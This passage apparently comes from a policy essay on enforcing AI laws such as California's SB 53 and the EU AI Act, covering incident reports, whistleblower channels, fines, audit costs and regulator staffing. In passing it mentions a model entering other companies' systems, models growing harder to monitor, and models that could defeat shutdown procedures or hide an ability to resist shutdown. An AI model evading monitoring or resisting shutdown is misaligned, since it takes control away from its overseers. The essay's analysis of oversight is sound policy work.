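The frontier laws give regulators much less evidence than such tests would. SB 1047 would have required annual independent audits, but SB 53 does not. California and New York rely mainly on companies' published frameworks and incident reports.

A small number of incident reports is as ambiguous as a low override rate, because a company may have overlooked incidents, as OpenAI did for weeks with the Medicare breach. Regulators can compare the reports with other evidence, such as complaints from companies whose systems a model has entered.

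According to Uuk, the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where these affected the EU, and how they changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. An open letter to EU leaders criticizes the fact that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and calls for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission already has the legal power to evaluate models itself, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

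Regulators know least about models that companies use only internally, because customers and outside researchers can't observe them. SB 53 requires large developers to send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. These summaries contain the company's conclusions but may omit the evidence behind them.

An employee may know, for example, that colleagues have switched off a monitoring tool to save time. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against staff who report certain catastrophic dangers or violations of the act, and requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections cover only employees whose jobs involve managing critical safety risks. An engineer on another team would have to rely on general employment law. In the EU, the AI Office has a confidential channel for reports from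 people who work with AI providers. Such channels are valuable, but regulators can't plan inspections around the chance that someone will speak up.

Penalties also deter less when regulators miss violations. If a regulator caught one violation in 17, as New York City's agency may have done, a $1 million fine would cost a company about $59,000 per violation on average. A bill that two US senators introduced in September would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. Daily fines give a company a strong reason to fix a known fault quickly but little reason to look for others.

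### Cost, secrecy and expertise

Companies can object that testing would add to an already expensive process. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a Commission estimate that compliance costs an extra €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. But if each of the 250 fictional loan applications took three minutes, the test would use 12.5 hours of officers' time, plus the work of preparing the files. A bank can easily afford that, but a small company might struggle, so regulators could reserve the test for systems whose errors do serious harm.

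The need for secrecy is a good reason not to publish everything, since a detailed description of a shutdown procedure could help an attacker, or a model, defeat it. It is a weaker reason to refuse a confidential inspection. An inspector can count the errors that human overseers miss, or measure how long a system takes to stop, without the model's weights or code.

Some audits require access to the system itself, and lawmakers should set the terms of that access beforehand. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York City's rules left auditors to work out how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Many employers rent their tools, so the employer and its auditor may both be unable to inspect them.

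The shortage of expertise is harder to address. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase its AI enforcement staff from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Private auditors could do some of the work, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution that found that both companies and outside auditors had fabricated data. A regulator could reduce this risk by assigning auditors itself and collecting their fees from the companies.

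Regulators could start with the tests that need the least expertise. An ordinary inspector can time a shutdown drill, and a banking supervisor can already recognize a badly judged loan. Finding out whether a model is concealing an ability to resist shutdown takes specialists, whom AI companies can usually pay far more than regulators can.
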